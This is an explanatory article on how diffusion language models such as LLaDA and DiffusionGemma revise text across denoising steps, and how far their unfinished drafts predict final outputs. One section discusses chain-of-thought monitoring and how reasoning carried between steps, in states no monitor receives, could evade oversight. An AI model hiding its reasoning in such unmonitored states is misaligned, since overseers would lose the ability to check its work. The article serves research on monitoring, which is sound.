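# Intermediate states of diffusion language models as evidence of what they will write

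## How diffusion language models write text, and what can be read midway

Diffusion language models are neural networks that write a whole passage at once and revise it over several passes. Most chatbots instead use models that produce text one piece at a time, from left to right. A diffusion model has a version of the entire passage from its first pass onwards, usually a poor one, and anyone with access to the running model can read it before the text is finished. Researchers have begun to ask how good these intermediate versions are as evidence of what the model will finally write.

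Diffusion language models adapt a method from image generators, which start from random noise and gradually remove it. The method is hard to apply directly to text, because text consists of tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary), and a token can't be slightly blurred. Most of the larger diffusion language models therefore corrupt text by replacing whole tokens, either with a blank "mask" or with other tokens picked at random, and learn to reverse the changes. Left-to-right generation was still the norm in August 2026, when *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) described diffusion as moving into the mainstream after the release of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion. In the developers' own tests (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Google DeepMind, 2026), DiffusionGemma wrote about 1,480 tokens a second, compared with 303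 for an accelerated version of Gemma 4, the left-to-right model it descends from, but scored lower than Gemma 4 on all 20 benchmarks.

### Writing from left to right

A left-to-right model, also called autoregressive, takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampling rule picks a token, the program appends it, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens under such a model as

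$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}).$$

Each factor depends only on the tokens to its left, and a token does not change once it is written. Halfway through a 200-token answer, an observer can read the first 100 tokens in their final form but none of the other 100. The network's hidden activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs, may already contain information about the remaining tokens, but nobody can read those numbers as words.

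### Writing with masks

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that is used in many of the experiments on unfinished text. For each training text, they drew a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hid each token with probability $t$, and scored the network on how well it predicted the hidden tokens. The network therefore trains on texts with anything from one token to every token hidden. It uses the context on both sides of a gap, while a left-to-right model has only the left side.

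To generate an answer, the program first creates a canvas, a fixed number of positions that are all filled with masks. The network predicts a token for every masked position in a single pass. The sampler, the part of the program that chooses tokens, then keeps some of these predictions and remasks the rest, meaning it turns them back into masks. The network runs again with the kept tokens as context, and the cycle repeats until no masks remain. Each pass and the choice that follows it make up one denoising step. In a step that lowers the masking rate from $t$ to $s$, the sampler remasks a share $s/t$ of the new predictions on average. With eight positions and four equal steps, it keeps an average of two tokens per step.

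The table shows an invented example of such a run, in which the model is asked why the ferry stayed in port. Each word stands for one token.

| Step | Top prediction at each position | Canvas after remasking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry not sail because the the weather | □ □ □ □ because the □ □ |
| 2 | The ferry not sail because the weather storm | □ □ not sail because the □ □ |
| 3 | It did not sail because the harbour closed | □ did not sail because the harbour □ |
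| 4 | It did not sail because the harbour froze | It did not sail because the harbour froze |

The early predictions are ungrammatical because the network fills each position without access to what the other positions receive in the same pass. After step 1, the canvas shows that a reason will follow but not which one, while the top predictions include a reason, the weather, that the finished sentence never mentions.

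LLaDA does not take back what it has written, although the word "remasking" suggests that it does. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends the model to images, states that a position that already has a token keeps it. Google's developer guide, *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, describes this as the main weakness of masked diffusion, since a wrong word stays even after the text around it has made the mistake obvious. But it is convenient for an observer, because any token LLaDA has written by step 10, for example, will also be in the final text.

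### Settings that change the view

The remasking rule is the first thing to check in any report of what a model "had" at some step, because it affects which tokens are visible. Nie and colleagues write that remasking should in principle be purely random, to match the way the training texts lost their tokens. In practice they also used low-confidence remasking, which masks again the predictions to which the network gave the lowest probability. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) recounts later work that found this improves the text. With random remasking, a crucial number is as likely to appear early as a comma. Low-confidence remasking leaves the tokens that are easy to predict in place first, so an important word may be missing only because it was hard to predict.

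Small adjustments to the confidence score also matter. LLaDA fills the unused end of its canvas with end-of-text tokens, which the program removes afterwards. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) set the confidence of that token to zero and got better results. With this change, the model fills in end-of-text tokens last, so its predictions can show how long the answer will be while the end of the canvas is still masked.

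Block decoding, which Nie and colleagues call semi-autoregressive, divides the canvas into equal blocks and fills them from left to right, with diffusion inside each block. A canvas of 256 tokens in blocks of 32 has eight blocks. If every block gets the same number of steps, a result at the very end of a worked solution cannot appear on the canvas before the last eighth of the run. It may have been a top prediction long before that, because the network predicts every masked position at every pass, including those in later blocks. Smaller blocks bring the procedure closer to ordinary left-to-right writing. *LLaDA 1.5* reports the best result from trying block lengths from 8 to 128 and answer lengths from 64 to 1,024, so two sets of figures for one model may come from quite different procedures.

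The number of tokens kept per step determines how many snapshots there are. If the sampler keeps one token at a time, a 256-token answer produces 256 unfinished versions; if it keeps 20, there are about a dozen. Using fewer steps produces text faster but, past some point, makes it worse, because the choice of each token can't depend on the others chosen in the same pass. "Halfway through decoding" is therefore a loose measure, since for the same answer it can mean after 128 steps of one token each or after about six steps of 20.

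*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such settings can change a headline figure. To measure what they call early answer convergence, Li and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and recorded when the correct answer first became the top prediction. This had happened by the halfway point in 24.2% of runs with low-confidence remasking and blocks of 32 tokens, and in 97.2% with random remasking and a single block of 256. They changed the remasking rule and the block length together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the difference. They also excluded every run that ended in a wrong answer.

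### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind announced DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 as an experimental open release (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026). The model has about 25 billion parameters, of which roughly 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Google DeepMind started from the finished Gemma 4 and taught it to denoise. The noise consists of random tokens instead of masks, a method the developers call multinomial or uniform diffusion. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes generation as follows.

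1. The network reads the prompt once and stores the result for all later passes.
2. The program fills a canvas of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. It also sets up a self-conditioning vector for each position, a list of numbers that will later carry the last step's prediction forward. At the start these are all zero.
3. The network takes in the canvas, the vectors and the stored prompt, and returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position. These distributions are its provisional predictions.
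4. The program sharpens the distributions, mildly at first and more strongly in later steps, and draws a candidate token for each position.
5. The sampler keeps the candidates at the positions where the network is most certain and overwrites all other positions with fresh random tokens.
6. The program computes new self-conditioning vectors from the distributions, and the network runs again.

The loop runs for at most 48 steps. It ends sooner if the predictions are nearly certain on average across the canvas and the top prediction at every position is unchanged from the previous step. In the developers' tests, the loop averaged about 12 steps, with 9 on GSM8K and 17 on competitive programming problems. The output is the top prediction at each position from the last pass.

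The selection rule in item 5 is entropy-bounded sampling. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one token has all the probability and high if many tokens share it. The sampler sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and keeps each one if the entropies before it add up to no more than 0.1. For example, if the five lowest entropies are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 1.10, the first three add up to 0.09, so the sampler keeps the fourth position. The first four add up to 0.29, so the fifth position goes back to noise. The sampler always keeps at least one position, and when nearly every position has entropy close to zero, it can keep almost the whole canvas in one step.

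Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, point out that the sampler makes this selection from scratch at every step, so a token it kept at step 5 can be noise again at step 6. Committing a token is therefore less final than in LLaDA, and an observer cannot treat the canvas as a growing part of the final text. The canvas is also harder to read, because undecided positions contain random words instead of the visible blanks that LLaDA uses. Without a record of which positions the sampler kept, separating draft from noise takes some guesswork.

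Self-conditioning addresses a different problem, which Dieleman explains is that an ordinary diffusion sampler has no memory apart from the canvas, so the network has to work out its predictions afresh at each step, even if they barely change. DiffusionGemma passes each step's predictions on to the next. For each position, it averages the embeddings of all tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them in the network), weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the prediction was 60% "harbour" and 40% "weather", the average is 0.6 of the first embedding plus 0.4 of the second. A small network layer processes this average before it joins the next pass. LLaDA's sampler has no such mechanism and loses a rejected prediction when it remasks the position, whereas in DiffusionGemma a rejected prediction can still influence the text through the averaged embedding.

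For texts longer than 256 tokens, DiffusionGemma fills several canvases in sequence. It freezes each finished canvas, adds it to the stored context and starts a new one full of random tokens. Outputs in the developers' speed tests averaged about 4,000 tokens with reasoning mode on, or roughly 16 canvases. The model therefore writes its canvases from left to right, as ordinary language models do token by token, and an unfinished canvas shows at most the next 256 tokens. When LLaDA uses a single large canvas, it works on its whole answer at once.

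After DiffusionGemma had learned to denoise, Google DeepMind put it through a second training stage that rewarded good answers and reduced the number of steps needed by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions. Some of the model's early certainty is therefore a product of training for speed, which matters for every later claim about how early its text takes shape. High certainty also doesn't guarantee good text. When the developers ran the model from before this second stage with only 48 steps, it often fell into loops of repeated tokens, its entropy collapsed, and the stopping rule ended the run early with bad text.

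### What there is to read

Between the first step and the last, a diffusion model passes through intermediate states of four kinds.

| State | What it consists of | Readable as words? |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas tokens | One token per position, with masks or random tokens at the undecided ones | Yes |
| Provisional predictions | For each position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary | Yes, as a ranked list of candidates |
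| Self-conditioning vectors | For each position, a list of numbers blended from the last step's predictions (in DiffusionGemma, not in LLaDA) | Not as they stand, though they can be approximated by a few likely tokens |
| Hidden activations | The numbers inside the network's layers during a pass | No |

Of the readable states, the provisional predictions contain the most information but are also the hardest to work with. For a single DiffusionGemma canvas, they consist of about 67 million probabilities per step, so in practice researchers look at only the top candidate or the top few at each position. These ranked lists do not show which candidates at different positions belong to the same sentence. For example, "weather" and "harbour" might compete at one position and "storm" and "froze" at the next, with nothing in the lists to show how the words pair up. Engels and colleagues expect this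 to make it difficult to reconstruct the alternative texts behind a model's predictions.

Researchers need an additional tool to read hidden activations. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a single property, such as the topic of the coming text. Another is the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to activations from an earlier layer to turn them into candidate tokens. Engels and colleagues report that they struggled to get the logit lens to work well on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers.

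### Three tests of an intermediate state

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people who oversee AI systems can have a second model check that text for signs of misuse or deception. Engels and colleagues note that several proposals for showing that a capable system is safe to deploy rely heavily on this kind of monitoring. Diffusion could make it easier, since a monitor might catch a harmful passage while it is still a draft, or find an option that the model dropped. It could also make monitoring harder if part of the reasoning takes place between steps, in states that no monitor receives. Engels and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain of computation without a readable state along the way. Its value for DiffusionGemma depends heavily on which of the four kinds of state one accepts as readable.

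"Does the draft show what the model will write?" mixes up several questions, and it helps to hold a state to three separate tests.

A state is **predictive** if it can be used to forecast the output. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model assigned nearly all the probability at positions beyond 55 to the token that marks the end of the text. The final answer was 50 tokens long.

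It is **causal** if changing it changes the output. When the same team removed every candidate with a probability below 3% from the self-conditioning vectors, benchmark scores did not change, so the scores did not depend on those candidates.

It is **complete** if it includes everything that mattered. In one number sequence, DiffusionGemma had to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and then replaced the 3, so the finished text lacked a digit that the calculation seems to have relied on.

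An intermediate state can have one of these properties without the others. LLaDA's rejected predictions can forecast the final text very well, but they are not causal in this sense, because the next pass never receives them. Altering them after the sampler had made its choice would change nothing. The random tokens on DiffusionGemma's first canvas contain no information about the answer, but they are causal, because a different draw can lead to a different text. Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish, since a single counterexample such as the vanished 3 disproves it. It is also the most expensive to monitor for. To catch that digit, a monitor would have to receive the predictions from every step, and Engels and colleagues warn that this would make its input much longer and the monitoring correspondingly expensive.

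## What the mathematics allows an unfinished text to reveal

Even a perfectly trained diffusion model would leave some things out of its unfinished texts, because the network predicts every masked position separately. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, write its prediction of the finished text $x_0$ from the current canvas $x_t$ as

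$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t).$$

A left-to-right model conditions each token on the tokens already chosen, but a masked diffusion model predicts all the masked positions from the same canvas $x_t$, without conditioning on the tokens that other positions receive in that step. When a step with random remasking lowers the masking rate from $t$ to $s$, the sampler draws separately for each masked position, and the token $v$ appears there with probability $(1 - s/t)\,p_\theta(v \mid x_t)$.

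### Options without a choice

Suppose a model has to complete "She moved to □ □", and the only possible answers are "New York" and "Los Angeles", which are equally likely. A perfect model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the second. Both sets of probabilities are correct, but choosing both words independently in the same step produces a mixed name half the time.

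| Name | True probability | Probability if the sampler draws both words at once |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% |

If the sampler keeps only "New", the next pass has that word as context and gives "York" a probability of 100%. Writing one token per pass therefore restores the true probabilities, but it is slow. *Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs* (2025) tries to reduce this trade-off between accuracy and speed.

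In *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example "He is from □ □", where a model that fills both positions together can write "San York". The same network writes a real city when it fills them one after the other. It has learned which words belong together, but when it fills both positions at once, it outputs a separate list of probabilities for each, and separate lists can't represent that information. For two positions of DiffusionGemma's canvas, the separate lists have about 524,000 entries in total, while a full list of probabilities for pairs of tokens would need about 69 billion. Mixed names also occur in practice. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) mentions "Los Diego" as typical of the errors common in parallel decoding.

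An observer can't recover the missing information from the lists either. If the first word of "□ □" is "Anna" or "Ben", the second is "laughed" or "wept", and all four sentences are equally likely, the model again shows 50/50 at both positions. It showed the same odds for the two cities, although there are now four possible texts instead of two. Webb, Shidani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* that this ambiguity exists for any two undecided positions. They construct two distributions over texts that give the same odds at every position, even though the two words are independent in one distribution and some combinations never occur in the other.

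They also calculate the cost of drawing such words together. The mismatch between the true distribution and the sampler's (measured as KL divergence) is at least the total correlation of the words, which for two words is

$$H(X_1) + H(X_2) - H(X_1, X_2),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Each city word on its own has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the whole name, so the cost is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Better training cannot reduce it. DiffusionGemma draws its candidates separately too, but its selection rule offers some protection. The entropy of one 50/50 position already exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the sampler would not keep both halves of the name in the same step. A sampler that keeps a fixed number of tokens per step has no such safeguard.

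The top candidates at each position can form an impossible text when read in a row as a draft. Suppose the possible cities are New York at 40%, San Diego at 30% and San Jose at 30%. "San" leads at the first position with 60%, and "York" leads at the second with 40%, so the top row reads "San York", which has no chance of being right. Webb and colleagues' test task is a more extreme case. Each text includes ten commands, of which exactly two are "add" and eight are "right". On a blank canvas, a perfect model gives "right" 80% at all ten positions, so the top row consists of ten "right" commands, which no valid text contains. A garbled first row therefore doesn't show that the model's predictions are wrong. Before the sampler has kept its first token, the lists may show a set of options from which none has yet been selected.

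Some newer models link their predictions across positions. Li, Shao and colleagues combine the network's separate predictions with a probabilistic circuit, a compact representation of which tokens go together. In one setting with 64 steps, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.0% to 56.4%. Anyone who read only the separate predictions of such a model would miss part of the information its sampler uses.

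### Fluent text needs fewer steps than correct text

Feng and colleagues asked how many steps an ordinary masked diffusion model needs to keep mixed names and similar errors rare, and proved that the answer depends on how quality is measured. They assume that the model's prediction at every position of every canvas is within a small error $\epsilon_{\text{learning}}$ of the truth.

Their positive result concerns fluency, which they measure by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens that an observer would be hesitating between at each point. They call it the token error rate, or TER. The result applies to n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the $n-1$ before it. For any such language $q$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, if the text is longer than $O((n-1)/\epsilon^{n+0.5})$ tokens, there is a masking schedule with $N = O((n-1)/\epsilon^n)$ steps whose output $p$ satisfies

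$$\log \mathrm{TER}(p) \le \log \mathrm{TER}(q) + \epsilon_{\text{learning}} + 4\epsilon \log |\mathcal{V}|,$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The length of the text does not appear in the number of steps. Precision is expensive, though: in a language with $n = 3$, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound on the steps by eight.

The negative result concerns the sequence error rate, the probability that the model writes a text the language does not allow. Feng and colleagues consider languages generated by hidden Markov models, which produce text from a chain of unseen states. With enough steps and a small enough learning error, a diffusion model can bring the sequence error rate for any such language below any chosen level. But there is a hidden Markov model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens such that, for any diffusion model with $\epsilon_{\text{learning}} < 1/128$ and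 any masking schedule, there is a constant $C$ for which the sequence error rate is above 1/2 when a text of length $L$ is written in $N = CL$ steps. Feng and colleagues conclude that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length. The proof covers one difficult language, so easier ones may need fewer steps.

A text full of city names shows why the two results are compatible. Suppose the sampler writes both halves of a name at once in 1% of cases, and as a result one name in 200 combines halves of two different names. The text reads well at any length, but a text with 100 names is free of mistakes about 61% of the time, and one with 1,000 names less than 1% of the time.

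The experiments fit this pattern. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to come close to the perplexity of left-to-right models. Even after 2,048 steps, they still generated some incorrect sequences, while the left-to-right models generated none. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a small diffusion model dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a more general bound on the sampling error after $T$ steps, which scales as $1/T$ times a measure of how much each token depends on the rest.

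Feng and colleagues analysed finished texts, but their results also apply to unfinished ones, because filling every remaining mask from the predictions at step 5 amounts to ending the run at step 5. Such a completion can read smoothly long before its facts and figures are consistent with each other, so its fluency is weak evidence that its content is settled. Feng and colleagues proved their results for masked diffusion with random remasking and left models that start from random tokens, such as DiffusionGemma, to further work.

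### Determined and displayed

If LLaDA always takes the most probable token and remasks by confidence, nothing in the run is random, so the same prompt and settings produce the same text, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The output is already **determined** before step 1, in that anyone could find it by running the program. This is also true of a left-to-right model that always takes the top token, so it is not evidence for or against planning. An observer needs to know whether the output is also **displayed**, meaning readable from the intermediate state without running the remaining steps.

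In the example with three cities, the highest probability on the canvas is 60% for "San", so the sampler keeps that word first. The probability of "York" then drops to zero, and a tiny difference between "Diego" and "Jose" decides the second word. If "Diego" is slightly ahead, the output was going to be "San Diego" from the start, even though "York" was the top word at the second position at step 1. This procedure could never have written "New York", although it was the most likely of the three cities. The 40% for "York" correctly described the texts that the model had learned from, but it was wrong as a forecast of this run.

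Random sampling sets a stricter limit. If the next draw decides between "New" and "Los", the current state does not contain the result, so no probe of the hidden activations can find it. The best possible forecast is a set of calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the tokens given a 70% chance should appear in the final text. Training pushes a model toward such probabilities. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the training loss for masked tokens is minimized only by the true probability of each hidden token given the visible ones.

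But these are the odds for texts like those in the training data, and a sampler can change them. For example, two unrelated positions might each have two possible tokens, split 60/40 at the first position and 50/50 at the second. A sampler draws a token at each, keeps the more probable one and remasks the other position. If it draws the 60% token at the first position, it keeps that token. If it draws the 40% token, it keeps the token at the second position instead and later draws again at the first. The 60% token therefore ends up in the text 84% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). DiffusionGemma also sharpens its distributions before each draw, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

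Webb and colleagues measured a similar distortion. In their task, a text consists of nine random digits, the ten commands and the resulting sum. When the sampler chose positions by confidence, every text was correct, but the distribution of tokens was about 29 times further from the training data than chance alone would explain. When they prescribed a suitable order by hand for the same model, the difference disappeared. Anyone who wants to use a figure such as "60% at step 3" as a forecast therefore has to check it first against finished runs with the same sampler.

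### What passes from one step to the next

A plain masked diffusion model such as LLaDA carries only its canvas tokens from one step to the next. If it assigns "harbour" a probability of 70% at step 4 and 75% at step 5, it computes the second figure from the canvas at step 5, without using the first.

Feng and colleagues mention a sampling method that skips the network's pass when no token has changed since the last step and reuses the old output. A top prediction that stays the same for 20 steps shows only that the tokens added in those steps did not change it, not that the model is holding on to an intention. The 20 predictions are also not independent pieces of evidence, since the same network made them all from nearly the same canvas.

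Keeping a token also loses information. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares a position where two tokens have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 with one where they have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80. If the sampler draws the second token in both cases, the next pass receives the same input, so the difference in certainty is lost. The paper calls this the sampling wall. LLaDA's canvas therefore doesn't show whether a word was chosen by a narrow or a wide margin.

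The canvas is the sampler's only memory and, as Dieleman notes in *Continuous diffusion language models*, it is fully observed. Anyone monitoring LLaDA can therefore read everything it carries from one step to the next, though not the computation within each pass.

Self-conditioning improves the text but loses this property. In *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models*, Cardei, Ta and Fioretto (2026) added it to already trained masked models. For models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the perplexity of the generated text fell from 42.89 to 23.72. Jo and colleagues pass on the hidden activations instead, and report reductions of up to 61% compared with earlier diffusion models. With either method, the prediction at step 5 can depend partly on the one at step 4. Cardei and colleagues' method carries forward word probabilities, which an observer can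 read, while activations need a tool to interpret them. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors lie somewhere in between, and only experiments can show how much of their content is readable. Dieleman also suspects that self-conditioning biases a model's distribution in ways that are hard to understand, which is another reason to check the model's probabilities against actual runs.

If a program reuses stored activations to save time, the current canvas may also no longer be enough to explain a prediction. Left-to-right models can keep their intermediate results for earlier tokens because later tokens never affect them. Nie and colleagues state that LLaDA is incompatible with this kind of storage. A new token anywhere on its canvas can change the activations at every position. If a program reused old activations anyway, as an approximation, its predictions would depend partly on an earlier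 canvas.

### Explaining a state and explaining the output

Saying that step 3 "explains" an answer can mean several things. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) separates these meanings using the example of a diffusion model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In state-level attribution, the question is what accounts for the prediction at one intermediate state, given the prompt and the earlier states. In denoising-stage attribution, it is which stage was most responsible for the output being Paris instead of another capital. In prompt-to-output attribution, it is which words of the prompt account for the answer.

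These questions need different tests. To test a single state, a researcher can change words in the prompt or on the earlier canvases and see how the prediction at that state changes. For a denoising stage, Nguyen proposes removing the stage or altering its noise, running the process to the end, and measuring how much the probability of the original answer changes. Nguyen's experiments cover other settings, mostly in a left-to-right model, so the proposal for denoising stages still needs testing.

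In the two-city example, the model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at step 1, and the sampler keeps "New". At step 2 the model gives "York" 100%, because "New" is already on the canvas. But step 1 decided the output, since choosing "Los" there would have led to "Los Angeles". An observer who looked for the first confident display of the full name would wrongly pick step 2.

By contrast, if "Paris" has nearly 100% probability at step 1, removing any one step may make no difference, since the network can predict the same word again from the prompt. The prediction at step 1 would then be an excellent forecast of the answer, even though no particular step would be responsible for it.

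## How early the final answer appears among the provisional predictions

It is unsurprising that a model can predict the capital of France at step 1, because the answer takes no working. Arithmetic word problems are harder because the answer depends on working that the model has not written yet. Even there, Li and colleagues found early answer convergence, with the correct answer often the model's top prediction well before the run ended. Their title says that these models know the answer before decoding, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports.

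### The hit rates

The table shows the share of LLaDA's correct GSM8K runs in which the top prediction had matched the answer key at least once by a given point.

| Remasking and blocks | Text added to the canvas | Match by 25% of steps | Match by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | None | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, one block of 256 | None | 88.5% | 97.2% |

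Li and colleagues do not explain why the first and last rows differ so much, but the difference may come from how the two samplers fill the canvas. Halfway through a run with blocks of 32, the canvas consists of 128 written tokens followed by 128 masks. If the solution is longer than 128 tokens, the network has to predict the answer without knowing how many lines of working will come before it, so the number has no obvious position. After a quarter of a run on a single canvas, random remasking has scattered about 64 tokens over the whole text. Some of them probably belong to the closing sentence, and a fragment such as "answer is" near the end shows where the number goes.

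The experiment with the added text supports this explanation. Li and colleagues put the suffix near the end of the canvas before the first step, followed by masks for the result. The halfway figure tripled even though they left the blocks and the remasking rule unchanged. In one problem they plotted in detail, the correct answer became the top prediction at step 88 instead of step 119. The suffix contains no information about the answer, so much of the delay in the first row probably came from uncertainty about where the answer would appear. But adding a suffix changes the run being observed, since the network takes the extra tokens into account at every step.

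Random remasking also produces some of its matches automatically. By the halfway point, the sampler has written half of all positions, chosen at random, so it has already written a one-token answer in roughly half the runs. These runs always match, because written tokens stay in place and every counted run ended correctly. But automatic matches can't explain the whole figure, since if half the runs match automatically, about 94% of the others must also have matched to reach 97.2%.

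### Prophet

Li and colleagues used early convergence to build Prophet, a rule that ends a run once the answer looks settled. It relies on logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. At step $k$ and position $i$, the confidence gap is the difference between the two highest logits, and Prophet averages it over the answer region $A$, the positions reserved for the answer:

$$g_{k,i} = L_{k,i}^{(1)} - L_{k,i}^{(2)}, \qquad \bar g_k = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} g_{k,i}.$$

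A gap of $g$ means that the top token is $e^g$ times as probable as the runner-up. Prophet stops when the average gap reaches a threshold that falls as the run progresses:

| Share of the run completed | Usual threshold | Threshold for GSM8K | Probability ratio at the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 33% | 7.5 | 8.0 | about 1,800 to 1 |
| 33% to 67% | 5.0 | 5.0 | about 150 to 1 |
| Over 67% | 2.5 | 3.5 | about 12 to 1 |

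It then fills every remaining mask with the top prediction in a single step. Because the rule uses an average, a large gap at one token can make up for a small gap at another. An answer of two tokens with gaps of 14 and 2 has an average gap of 8, which is enough to stop a GSM8K run in its first third, even though the second token is only about seven times as probable as the next most likely option.

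Prophet's largest speed-up was 3.4 times, on Sudoku with Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model built from a left-to-right model. The puzzles used a canvas of 24 tokens, which normally takes 24 steps. Prophet stopped after about seven on average, and accuracy stayed at 89.0%. On GSM8K, Prophet stopped LLaDA after an average of 160 of 256 steps, a speed-up of 1.63 times, and LLaDA answered 77.9% of the problems correctly, compared with 77.1% in full runs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the speed-up was only 1.20 times.

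These results are clearly better evidence about forecasting than the hit rates in one respect, because Prophet's stopping rule does not use an answer key. On tasks with a short, clearly located answer, the model's confidence can evidently identify a point at which the provisional answer is about as accurate as the finished one.

But early and finished answers can differ even when they are equally accurate overall. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Prophet raised LLaDA's accuracy from 34.4% to 46.1%, so the early answer must have differed from the finished one on at least 11.7% of the questions. A faster run also doesn't always mean that the answer settled early. When Li and colleagues limited LLaDA to 128 steps on GSM8K, it still scored 76.2%. This saved more steps than Prophet does, at almost the same accuracy, without testing whether the answer had converged.

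Two later papers that propose competing methods report much worse results for Prophet. In *Just on Time*, Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.5% to 64.4% with LLaDA and from 81.1% to 68.6% with Dream, using the usual thresholds, which are looser than those Li and colleagues chose for GSM8K. In *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Dream's accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 79.9% to 26.7% when Prophet stopped after about 33 of 256 steps. On summaries of news articles, Prophet stopped after about 16 of 512 steps, and the quality score fell from 24.4 to 2.8. They attribute this to Prophet measuring confidence in only a small region, where a few positions can become certain while the rest of the text is still unresolved. Li and colleagues recommend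 Prophet only for tasks with an identifiable answer region.

### Why a hit rate is not a forecast

The figure of 97.2% is not the probability that a provisional answer read halfway through a run will be the run's final answer. Li and colleagues counted only runs that ended correctly, which an observer can't identify in advance. They counted a run from the first time its prediction matched the correct answer, even if the prediction later changed. They also compared the predictions with the correct answer instead of the answer that the run itself ended with, so a wrong answer that appeared at step 1 and never changed would not count, even though it would perfectly forecast the output.

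The following numbers are invented to show how large the difference can be. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, 70 of them correctly, and an observer records its top answer halfway through each run.

| Top answer halfway through (invented numbers) | Runs that end correctly | Runs that end wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 50 | 9 |
| The wrong answer that the run ends with | 0 | 6 |
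| Some other wrong answer | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 30 |

Suppose also that in 13 of the 20 runs in the third row that end correctly, the correct answer was on top earlier, lost its place and later regained it. The hit rate is then (50 + 13) / 70, or 90%. But the observer sees the final answer halfway through in only 50 + 6 of the 100 runs, or 56%.

The published figures don't allow the same calculation for LLaDA, though they give some idea of the effect. With the suffix and blocks of 32, LLaDA answered 77.1% of GSM8K problems correctly, so the 75.8% of correct runs with a match by halfway are about 58% of all runs. Counting only correct runs excludes more runs under random remasking, the setting with the earliest matches. In a comparison with answers of 128 tokens, LLaDA scored 63.8% with random remasking and 71.3% with low-confidence remasking, so random remasking may also leave more of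 the difficult problems out of the count.

Counting from the first match matters most when there are few possible answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, Li and colleagues report that up to 99% of correct runs had a match by the halfway point. Each question has four options, so a model that wavered between them would soon reach the correct one by chance.

Li and colleagues looked separately at GSM8K runs that ended with a wrong answer, and found that the answer usually last changed in the final 20% of the steps. They regard this as a safeguard, because an answer that keeps changing is unlikely to trigger Prophet. It also means that a provisional answer seen halfway through such a run will usually change before the end. These figures are not directly comparable with those for correct runs, which record when the provisional answer first matched the final one, not when it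 last changed. In block decoding, the answer also tends to be in a late block, where predictions may keep changing whether or not they end up correct.

### Correct answers that disappear

In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) also counted runs that ended in a wrong answer. At each step, they filled in the whole text with the top predictions and extracted the answer, then checked whether it was correct at any step. The table gives their results for LLaDA with 128-token answers and 64 steps. SVAMP contains short elementary word problems, and MATH500 contains high-school competition problems. In Countdown, the model must combine three given numbers to reach a target. The last column is calculated from their figures.

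| Benchmark | Correct at the end | Correct at some step | Found and lost | Found and lost, as a share of wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.5% | 12.0 points | 38% |
| MATH500 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 12.8 points | 18% |
| SVAMP | 84.0% | 91.3% | 7.3 points | 46% |
| Countdown | 20.3% | 28.1% | 7.8 points | 10% |

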